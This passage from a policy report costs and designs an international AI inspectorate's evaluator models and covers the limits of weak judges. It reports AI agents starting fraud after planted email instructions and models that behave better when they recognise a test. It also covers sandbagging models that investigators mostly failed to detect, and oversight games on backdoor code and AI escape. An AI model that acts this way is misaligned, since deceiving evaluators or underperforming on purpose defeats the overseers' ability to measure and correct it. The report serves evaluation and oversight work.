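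The usual cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. One model, asked whether a named person's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test, explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator objected that it encouraged the test. Local law also caused difficulties. Canada's annotators, who worked on the Cantonese answers, noted that a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright has expired in Canada.

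The July exercise gave agents tasks that involved fraud or leaking private information. In one, an email contained a planted instruction to send money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large closed model, acting as judge, disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. A smaller open-weight judge disagreed on 23% to 41%. The smaller model's developer claims support only for English, so the comparison is weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

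In its worst languages, neither judge was clearly more useful than one that answered "fail" every time. Such a judge would disagree with the annotators on roughly 35% of tasks, because the two agents passed only about 35% on average. Both judges had most trouble with Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and both were usually too lenient. In one task, an agent started moving money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges treated the request as harmless. In another, the judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

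Much of the rest of what went wrong had little to do with the judges:

- **Faulty tools.** An imitation of GitHub's search didn't accept GitHub's ordinary search syntax, so agents that knew the real site failed.
- **Translation.** Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that the task relied on. Checking code that mixed English with Farsi, which reads from right to left, was particularly tiring.
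- **Missing files.** In the part of the exercise on cyberattacks, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test computers in 40% of one agent's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may understate what the agents could do.
- **Incapacity that looked like caution.** Agents were less likely to obey some planted instructions in Farsi than in English. Canada's team concluded that they were worse at following Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as they improved.

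An inspectorate could run into the last of these faults with any weak model. If a model stays within a limit on dangerous behaviour only because it is incompetent, the limit will not hold for long. Fixing the four faults requires people who know the languages and who test the tools before the target models use them, and a better evaluator model would not remove any of the faults.

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and their tools for the July exercise, but Singapore ran the tasks and scored them with its own instruments. There is no record of Canada running models in any of the exercises either, so money alone doesn't explain who runs them. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a bigger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that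 every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Members of an inspectorate could each repeat a test on their own machines if they could download its evaluator model, which is a fairly strong argument for making that model open.

### When the target recognises the test

If a target behaves better because it has recognised a test, the result overstates its safety. Agents in the July exercise sometimes recognised that they were being tested. One created a false identity as asked, but added that it was crucial to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". The annotators counted at least seven such cases among the English tasks.

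Newer models notice more often that they are being tested. In Bloom's tests of 16 models, the only ones that repeatedly mentioned they might be in an evaluation were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and Grok 4. In Petri 2.0's January 2026 results, Gemini 3 Pro did so notably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though still far less than recent Claude models. These counts include only what a model writes down, so a model that recognised a test without mentioning it would look the same as one that didn't recognise it.

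Petri's developers distinguish two sources of suspicion. Some clues are part of the scenario, such as an unusual amount of authority or a convenient secret, and the test depends on them. Others come from the auditor's mistakes, such as a user who behaves implausibly or two tool results that contradict each other. To reduce these mistakes in version 2.0, the developers rewrote the instructions with more concrete detail, so that the auditor had less to make up, and added a second model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends implausible ones back for rewriting.

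On Claude models, the new instructions alone cut mentions of testing by a median of 21.7%, the checker alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. With both, a model that had mentioned testing in 30% of conversations would still do so in about 16%. But the added realism also meant that the auditor placed temptations later in the conversation and surrounded them with routine material, so some targets missed them. As a result, several models scored lower for taking drastic action on their own initiative, though their behaviour probably hadn't improved.

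The third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, Dish places the target inside the software that surrounds it in real use, with that software's own system message and tools. The auditor then has much less to invent. Anthropic has also given auditors a library of real system messages, tool definitions and program code to use when they build a scenario themselves.

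For an inspectorate, both methods shift part of the burden from the evaluator model to the company under inspection. A frontier model may imitate a bank's email system more convincingly than Apertus could, but neither will match the real one. If an agreement obliged companies to hand over the software in which their models actually run, a weaker auditor could manage with it. The auditor would still have to write what the simulated people say, and a target that reads more perceptively than the auditor writes will keep noticing signs of a test. More realistic software can only delay that.

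### What to publish and what to keep back

Anyone can download Petri, Bloom and the instructions that come with them. States could therefore examine every line of an evaluator built on them, and Kenya or Canada could run it without asking Singapore. But a developer could also download them and train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on those tests without changing how the model behaves elsewhere.

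This can happen even if nobody cheats, because tests end up in training data, which Anthropic gives as one reason for building Bloom. Gupta and colleagues add that if Bloom's own scenarios end up there too, models may become better at recognising such tests. Publishing an evaluator model poses a larger risk than publishing a list of questions, because developers with a copy can rehearse against it as often as they like.

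Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors make their procedures transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, while also protecting those procedures against gaming. For confidential material, they suggest full reports for a company's board and sometimes its regulator, and shortened ones for the public.

An inspectorate could settle most of this by publishing some parts of its evaluator and keeping others secret. The base model, its training data and the testing software should be public, because a state would look there for a backdoor and because knowing them does relatively little to help a developer cheat. The seed instructions, which are the easiest part to replace, should stay secret until the inspectorate has used them. Bloom generates different scenarios each time it runs, even from the same instructions, so a developer that obtained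 last year's transcripts would have examples of the test but not the exact scenarios its model would face.

The hardest decision is whether to publish the final fine-tuned parameters. A state accused of a violation will want to examine the model that produced the evidence, and keeping it secret looks bad, but publishing it would let every laboratory practise on it. The better choice is probably to keep the current version private, let member states' experts test it on the inspectorate's premises, and publish each version when its successor takes over. If the inspectorate publishes a hash of each version's parameters when it starts using them, anyone can later confirm that the released version is the one it used. A state could then rerun a disputed test in full, perhaps a year after the finding, which is slow but a much shorter wait than the CTBTO's members had for NET-VISA.

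Keeping test questions secret also depends on where the target model runs. Anthropic ran Petri's first tests through the same public APIs that customers use, so each developer's servers received every message the auditor sent. An inspectorate that tested models this way would reveal its questions to the developers. To keep them secret, it would have to run a copy of the target on machines the developer cannot monitor. Otherwise, it would have to treat each question as known to the developer after its first use.

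## What a judge can establish about a model stronger than itself

An evaluator trained by a public body would probably be weaker than most of the models it tested. It could still help prove that a model had done something, provided a machine or an expert could confirm it. It would save less expert labour than its accuracy suggests. Neither it nor a stronger evaluator could show that a model lacked a dangerous ability.

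### How a weak judge reverses a ranking

Suppose inspectors mark two models on 100 yes-or-no questions, using the judge's answers as the answer key. The judge is right on 80. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and Model B is right on the same 80 and 15 more. Where the judge is wrong, a model loses a mark for answering correctly. A therefore gets 95 and B gets 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

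Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every target model correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Real models don't always meet that condition, but the problem remains. When Llama 3 70B marked ten leading models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the resulting ranking was badly out of order, although Llama gets 79% of the questions right. A judge whose marks are right 85% of the time can put a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. Without further information, inspectors could rely on its ranking of two models only if their scores were more than 30 points apart.

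### Correcting the judge with expert labels

The usual remedy is to have experts score a small random sample of the answers and see how far the judge is off:

estimate = judge's average on a large set + (experts' average − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 400 others, it accepts 89% and the experts accept 84%, so it is 5 points too generous and the corrected estimate is 85%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this method is right on average for samples of any size. But any single estimate depends on which answers the experts graded.

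The judge's verdicts reduce that element of luck only as far as they track the experts' verdicts. If r is the correlation between the two and n is the number of expert labels, then with unlimited verdicts from the judge

effective number of labels = n / (1 − r²)

With 400 expert labels, this gives:

| Correlation r | The 400 labels are worth | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 400 | ±4.9 |
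| 0.3 | 440 | ±4.7 |
| 0.5 | 533 | ±4.2 |
| 0.7 | 784 | ±3.5 |

The margins are for 95% confidence and a true rate near 50%, where they are widest. They shrink slowly as labels are added because they are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels. At a correlation of 0.3, a judge replaces 40 labels however many answers it reads, which saves an expert 20 hours at half an hour per label. At 0.7 it saves a worthwhile 192 hours.

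### Why the saving stops at half

The main result of Dorner and colleagues is that r² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the target's answers are. The judge can then save at most half of the labels that would otherwise be needed.

Suppose the target gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes when marking them. The judge is most useful if it catches all 10 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10 right ones, so that half of its rejections are wrong. If it misses some of the target's mistakes, that fraction stays the same and it catches fewer mistakes. In the best case r² is 0.44, and 400 labels combined with the judge's marks are as informative as 720 labels alone. As the two error rates fall together toward zero, r² approaches 0.5.

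In the full proof, r² depends on three rates: how often the target is right, how often the judge accepts right answers, and how often it rejects wrong ones. The proof finds the maximum of r² over all permitted combinations of these rates. The Cramér–Rao bound, a standard theorem on the precision of unbiased estimates, shows that no correction can beat the formula with the same data.

The limit is lower if the target is right whenever the judge is, as in the example of models A and B. In that case, 400 labels are worth at most 450. The limit is higher if the judge is better than the target. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the target could make each label worth up to four.

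In experiments with the leading models of 2024, the gain on MMLU stayed below a factor of two except when they judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chat answers that experts had also compared, the gain came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped a little, but the gain was still below two when the model being judged was stronger than the judge. The limit is mathematical, so it also applies to newer models.

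The result assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the experts' labels are correct, and that the experts' sample is random. It also applies only when the judge is less accurate at judging than the target is at its task, so an inspectorate can avoid this limit where judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, recognising a refusal is easier than writing a working protocol.

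But a judge can fall short even when judging is easy. In a safety test, a "right" answer is an acceptable one, so a target that behaves well 99% of the time is more accurate than a judge that is right 97% of the time, however capable the judge is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them along with 290 harmless ones. The judge is right 97% of the time, but adding its verdicts makes each expert label worth only 1.26 labels used without the judge.

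This judge would still be very useful for finding violations. Experts could find 90 of the 100 harmful answers by reading only the 380 flagged answers instead of all 10,000. The factor of two limits how efficiently inspectors can measure a rate, which matters if an agreement caps a model's harmful help at 1% of cases. For such pass-or-fail decisions, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes estimating the judge's error rates from the labelled sample and building them into the test to control the risk of a wrong decision.

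### When the target is trying to win

Dorner and colleagues' theorem does not require the target to resist. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied targets that do, using four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They took up to 14 models whose general ability people had rated by voting on their answers, and gave each one separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess:

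chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An opponent rated 400 points higher in a game should therefore win ten times out of eleven.

In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a weaker model that cannot see the source text decides which is right. On three of the four sets of questions, judges improved with general ability while debaters did not. Encouragingly, this suggests that a more persuasive debater gains little when its opponent is equally persuasive. In another game, the opponent plants a backdoor in a program and the overseer tries to find it. Opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did, mainly because stronger models more often produced a working backdoor, though they were no better at hiding it.

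From the trends in these results, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the hidden killer in a party game) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames (stopping an AI from escaping its company) | 9.4% |

The debate figure is by far the highest, but a judge guessing at random would score 50% in debate, while a random player almost never wins the other games. Success generally falls further as the gap widens, with debate levelling off at about 50%.

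The estimates already include help from intermediate models, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check has to succeed, and three checks that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. An inspectorate would probably also have to borrow the intermediate models from companies.

The percentages are only a rough warning. The strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart, so the team never observed a gap of 400, and the models were playing assigned roles.

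Newer tests of debate have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over little-known claims about science and technology. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single model arguing for one answer did not help.

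Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the three small open-weight judges improved, and one, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Those three are the closest in size to what a public body could easily train.

Debate may be the wrong format for weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the strong models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. This raised the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average and slightly lowered those of stronger judges. An inspectorate would have to use this format carefully, because two models that agree may both be wrong or may share an incentive to mislead.

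### Answers that a machine can check

The surest way to work around a weak judge is to use tests that need very little judgement to score. A few lines of code can check for the secret strings in the cyberattack example. If a target writes a formal mathematical proof, a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step, even if the inspectors cannot follow the proof. They need only make sure that the statement proved is the one they care about. Running a program on tests gives weaker evidence, because a program that passes fifty tests may fail the next or contain a backdoor that no test triggers.

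Many tasks are only partly checkable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave judges a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, then added a critic, a second copy of the stronger model that could agree or object. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only from the model that wrote the solution. In one of those three pairings, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and the model it judged could solve 62.5%. Scores improved largely because judges approved fewer wrong answers.

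The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them. Extra rounds of argument added nothing in any pairing, so one critique is enough.

This suggests a safe use for borrowed frontier models. If a critic asserts that a program fails on a certain input, inspectors can check by running the program on that input, no matter who made the critic. A biased critic could fail to report its maker's mistakes, so an inspectorate should use critics from rival companies. Five pairings are too few to be sure when the method works, but an inspectorate could test its own judge and critic on problems with known answers before relying on them.

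### Reading how the target worked

A judge may also learn about a target's ability from how it solves easy problems. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a test in which an AI judge saw only correct solutions. The judge compared a new model's solutions with those of models from the previous half-year, whose abilities were known, and researchers used the comparisons to predict how the new model would do on harder problems. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed that each new model was as good as the average older one, and it did not grow as the new models pulled further ahead.

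An inspectorate could use this method to estimate whether a new model is better at hacking than last year's, even when both get full marks on the old test. The method worked best for programming and cybersecurity. It failed badly when the kind of model changed. Judges from late 2024 greatly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. A model that deliberately worked clumsily might also fool the method, and the study did not set out to test models that were hiding their ability.

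Hiding the target's reasoning made the error three to four times larger in programming, cybersecurity and science. In cybersecurity, hiding the target's use of tools increased the error by about as much. Companies often withhold their models' reasoning from customers, so an agreement should entitle inspectors to see it. Without access to the reasoning, the method was still better than the simple average for all six closed models tested, but only on programming.

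### More computing and narrower training

Collecting more verdicts from one judge will not overcome the factor-of-two limit, because the formula already assumes unlimited verdicts. Several judges could do better if they made different mistakes. If seven judges were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 87% of the time.

Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion between copies of one model could do harm. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one only 18% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%. An inspectorate should therefore use its computing power to diversify the models on a panel before adding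 more judges.

Longer reasoning cannot supply missing knowledge either, as Apertus 1.5's science scores showed. Extra time helps more when the judge can run experiments, such as trying thousands of inputs on a suspicious program. Using a larger model as the judge is another option, since *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that bigger models were generally better at answering questions and at judging answers.

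Narrow training can overcome the limit if it makes the judge more accurate at judging than the target is at its task. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that fine-tuned judges often outperform larger frontier models that have only been given instructions. The Salesforce judge, for example, matched GPT-5 at finding faulty steps in mathematics.

Skill learned through narrow training may not carry over. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), models trained to score answers in one domain did about 5 points worse in a second domain than models trained in that domain, even though all the labels were correct. Singh and colleagues ask whether a fine-tuned judge stays reliable as the models it judges improve. An inspectorate would need expert-scored examples of each kind of violation, and new ones from each generation of target models to check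 that its judge still worked.

### Human experts

Every correction described so far depends on expert labels, and the factor-of-two limit on how far a judge can reduce the number needed applies to human judges too. Dorner and colleagues point out that hurried or poorly instructed human markers save no more expert labels than an AI judge of the same accuracy, so an inspectorate could not make up for the shortage of biologists by hiring students.

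Debate could make non-specialists more useful as judges, but not accurate enough to support an accusation. In Carro and colleagues' best arrangement, groups voted after a debate, with more confident members' votes counting for more, and were right 65.3% of the time. Individual judgments made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. Specialists would presumably do better, though the study did not test them.

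Experts are most valuable for labelling the random sample, confirming what the judge flags, and writing worked examples of dangerous tasks, because only they can do this work. If a target surpasses every available expert in some subject, inspectors will have no reliable labels for correcting the judge and will have to rely on whatever a machine can check.

### What inspectors could report

| Finding | Could a weaker evaluator support it? |
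|---|---|
| The target broke into 240 of 300 practice computers | Yes, code can confirm each success |
| The target planted a flaw in a program | Yes, if someone can trigger the flaw; showing intent is harder |
| The target gave harmful help in about 4% of answers to a fixed set of prompts | Yes, with expert labels on a random sample |
| The new model is a better hacker than last year's | Probably, given full transcripts and no major change in how models work |
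| The target never deceives its users | No |
| The target cannot help anyone make a dangerous pathogen | No |

The last two findings are claims of absence, and repeated testing is weak evidence for them. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, there is about a 5% chance that 300 attempts will all fail. Observing 300 failures in a row therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 1%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would produce ten successes on average. The result also covers only one task and one way of asking.

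The calculation also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether skilled investigators could detect models that deliberately underperform in tests. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of which did this, and a second team had to find out which. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models, reading transcripts and examining their internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, which was still worse than guessing.

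Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity flagged one of the underperforming models, but they also flagged honest ones. Retraining was the most effective method. Retraining on one correct worked example of the test task restored full performance in every model that had been holding back. It sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score after retraining did not prove that a model had been holding back.

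For an inspectorate, recovering a hidden ability matters more than proving that somebody hid it. Inspectors could retrain a copy of the target on an expert's worked example, test it again and report the higher score. They would need the target's parameters, an expert able to do the dangerous task, and a good idea of which task to look for, because training on other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that hidden abilities may be easier to recover from models built to underperform for an experiment than from models that deliberately underperform without having been built to.

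A stronger evaluator would search more thoroughly, but its failure to find an ability still wouldn't prove that the model lacks it. After a failed search, inspectors can honestly report only that they did not find the ability with the access, methods and hours they had. An agreement could set those three terms in advance. A developer would then pass if it let inspectors complete the search and they found nothing, and nobody would have to certify that the model was safe.

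## The cases compared: what three versions would cost and who could supply them

The cases range from a judge model that university researchers fine-tuned on eight chips to a language model that ran on 4,096. The computing costs in this table are what the same chip time would cost to rent in late 2026.

| Model and builder | Training compute | Money | Time | Openness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
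| NET-VISA (CTBTO and outside researchers) | Tiny by comparison | Unknown | 16 years from workshop to approval | Open-source licence planned for signatory states | Cut missed events by 55% |
| Apertus 1.0 70B (Swiss public institutions) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Time on a public machine, worth $18 million | 2024 to September 2025 | Fully open | About two years behind the best American models |
| EuroLLM-22B (universities and Unbabel) | 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP | Grant of chip time worth $5 million, for three models | About two years from the application | Parameters, code and much of the data | Strong at translation, weak at science |
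| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM's 20 partners) | 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP | €37.4 million for the whole three-year project, plus chip time | 22 months | Fully open, with some data still to come | Base model only |
| Solar Open (Upstage, for South Korea's contest) | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Government-leased chips, worth $7 million | About three months of pretraining | Open-weight | Passed the originality ruling |
| Prometheus 13B (university researchers and partners) | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass over the data | Under $100 a pass, plus fees for GPT-4 | Nine hours a pass | Built on an open-weight model | Matched GPT-4 on a small test, but not on larger ones |
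| FARE-20B (Salesforce) | 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About $4,400 | Unknown | Built on an open-weight model | Matched GPT-5 at finding faulty steps, but not at picking correct answers |

No row gives the full cost. Governments owned or leased the chips for most of the pretrained models, and universities or companies already paid many of the people who built the models. An inspectorate would have neither advantage, so any estimate of its costs has to start from the price of computing.

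### The price of a GPU-hour

Renting an Nvidia H100 cost $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to the market measure in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). In mid-October, completed rentals averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The largest cloud providers list much higher prices. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives $6.88 for Amazon and $11.06 for Google, compared with $3.99 for Lambda, a specialist in AI computing.

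A customer who commits for a year pays less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 per GPU-hour in March, up from $1.70 the previous October. Prices may now be starting to fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The costings below use $2.95, though an inspectorate that planned ahead could probably pay somewhat less.

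It should also consider older chips. A B200, the newer chip that Upstage used, rents for $9.52 an hour, more than three times as much as an H100. Upstage got about 520 trillion useful operations per second from each B200, while Meta got 400 trillion from each H100. The comparison is rough because the two models had different designs, but at these prices the H100 does more than twice as much work per dollar.

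### A judge on open base models

The cheapest version worth having is the judge described earlier, fine-tuned on three different open base models. The FARE recipe used about 2.5 million samples. With 2,500 tokens in each, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them takes

6 × 70 billion × 6.25 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Writing the trial verdicts adds about half as much computation, bringing the total to roughly 4 × 10²¹ operations. That takes 2,800 GPU-hours at Meta's speed, or 28,000 at a tenth of that speed, the more cautious assumption used earlier for FARE. At the slower speed, three base models take 84,000 GPU-hours. If the team needs five attempts at each, that rises to 420,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.2 million.

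Staff cost more than that. Ten engineers and five subject experts would be a reasonable team, with three of the experts scoring 10,000 transcripts a year. At $250,000 a person, including pensions and overheads, the team would cost $3.8 million a year.

Running the judge is a further cost. Suppose the inspectorate tests 50 models a year and puts each through 17,000 staged conversations, as many as in 100 of the full Petri runs costed earlier. At 40 GPU-hours per run, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 200,000 GPU-hours to act as both auditor and judge. Reading 100 billion tokens of company logs with a 70-billion-parameter model would add about 40,000, and the total of 240,000 GPU-hours would cost $0.7 million. This excludes the cost of running the target models, which an agreement could reasonably assign to their developers.

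The whole programme costs about $6 million a year. That includes replacement, because the estimate assumes the team fine-tunes new base models and scores new transcripts every year.

The running costs may fall. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that continued, then a year later the same $0.7 million of testing would cost about $55,000. But the target models will have improved too, and inspectors would probably spend the saving on longer tests and stronger judges.

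The judge's quality will depend mostly on its base models. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, which likens this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for some skills, with six to seven months for cyberattacks and about seven for a visual test based on assembling IKEA furniture. In August the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

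These figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Because public questions leak into training data, the private benchmarks probably better predict how a base model would perform on an inspectorate's own material.

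If fine-tuning and testing took three months, the judge would be seven to thirteen months behind the frontier when it entered service, and another year behind after a year of use. Replacing it every six months would add $1.2 million a year in computing costs, which seems worth paying if the staff can keep up with that schedule.

A bigger base model is also affordable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi-K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose. Ordinary fine-tuning of every parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for Kimi-K3. That would fill 560 H100s, not counting the memory needed to process the training text. Renting those chips for a month costs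 about $1.2 million.

### A model of Apertus's size from nothing

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, price a training run with this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the usual training precision, and the Swiss team achieved about 29% of that. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, this gives

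6.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.29 × 3,600) × $2.95 ≈ $18 million

The six million GPU-hours would cost $12 million at $2 and $18 million at $3, before staff and before any trial runs.

Trial runs can cost far more than the final one. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models they released. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. At those proportions, an $18 million final run implies a total of $80 million to $188 million.

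An inspectorate should be able to stay at or below the bottom of that range, because it could copy a published recipe and would not develop video models or several products at once. EuroLLM's grant allowed three times the GPU-hours needed at Meta's speed. The same multiple would give the inspectorate 13 million GPU-hours, at a cost of $38 million, while MiniMax's proportion would give it 27 million, at $80 million. Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to need fewer experiments. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not, so copying may save less than expected.

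The Apertus team had more than fifty people, but some worked part-time, so fifty full-time staff is a plausible equivalent. Employing them would add $25 million over two years. The inspectorate would still have to turn the resulting model into a judge, at the cost already described.

The inspectorate could replace the model every two years and upgrade it in between. The upgrade to Apertus 1.5 took 0.8 million GPU-hours, or $2.3 million, which is about 13% of the computing used for the original model. Averaged over the two-year cycle, the total cost is about $40 million to $60 million a year.

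That is seven to ten times the price of the judge built on open base models, and the result would probably be worse at judging. Apertus was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared, whereas the best open-weight models are less than a year behind. The extra money would pay for provenance, which is worth it only if member states would reject findings from a judge with a foreign base model even after three different base models had agreed and experts had checked a sample.

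### A model close to the frontier

The cost of the newest frontier models is uncertain because their developers seldom disclose it. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, released in July 2025, according to *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the costliest run in Epoch's database up to July 2026 also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. An earlier Epoch AI analysis projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

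A final run near the late-2026 frontier might therefore cost $500 million to $1 billion. At a rental price of $2.95 per GPU-hour, that is 170 million to 340 million GPU-hours. The conversion is rough because the cost estimates spread the cost of hardware over its working life instead of using rental prices. The run would take 70 to 140 days on 100,000 H100s, the upper end of the range Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training cluster.

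Adding trial runs in the same proportions as before raises the cost to between $2.2 billion and $10.4 billion. This is in line with what AI companies spend, though it looks large for an evaluator. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, although much of that would have gone on serving customers.

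Three hundred engineers at industry pay of $500,000 to $3 million each would cost $150 million to $900 million a year. Running such a model might take ten times as much computing as running the smaller evaluators and cost about $7 million a year, which would barely change the total. The inspectorate would have to pay most of the training cost again about once a year, and that cost would probably rise each time.

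Following the frontier is much cheaper than reaching it first. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over twelve months in 2024 and 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch's index of cyber skills. Costs have presumably risen since, so an inspectorate might pay several hundred million dollars a year to follow the frontier.

The inspectorate would have trouble copying the method, though. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, and an inspectorate could hardly do that to a company it inspects. And if its model caught up with Z.ai's, it would be about as capable as one that anyone can download for free.

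| | Judge on open base models | Apertus-sized model | Near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training, GPU-hours | 84,000 | 6 million | 170–340 million |
| Training with trial runs, GPU-hours | 420,000 | 13–27 million | 750 million–3.5 billion |
| Price of that computing | $1.2 million | $38–80 million | $2.2–10.4 billion |
| Staff | 15 | 65, including the judge's 15 | 300 |
| Staff cost per year | $3.8 million | $16 million | $150–900 million |
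| Computing for evaluations per year | $0.7 million | $0.7 million | $7 million |
| Replacement | Every year | Every two years, with an upgrade between | Every year |
| Total per year | $6 million | $40–60 million | $2.4–11 billion |

### Beside the budgets of existing bodies

The IAEA has €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of its operating budget (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). The other figures in this table are approximate and are from recent years. OPCW stands for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The percentages assume exchange rates of $1.15 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound.

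| Body | Yearly budget | Judge on open base models | Apertus-sized model | Near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, nuclear verification | €171.4 million | 3% | 20–30% | At least 12 times the budget |
| CTBTO | About $130 million | 5% | 31–46% | At least 18 times |
| OPCW | About €85 million | 6% | 41–61% | At least 24 times |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | 7% | 47–70% | At least 28 times |

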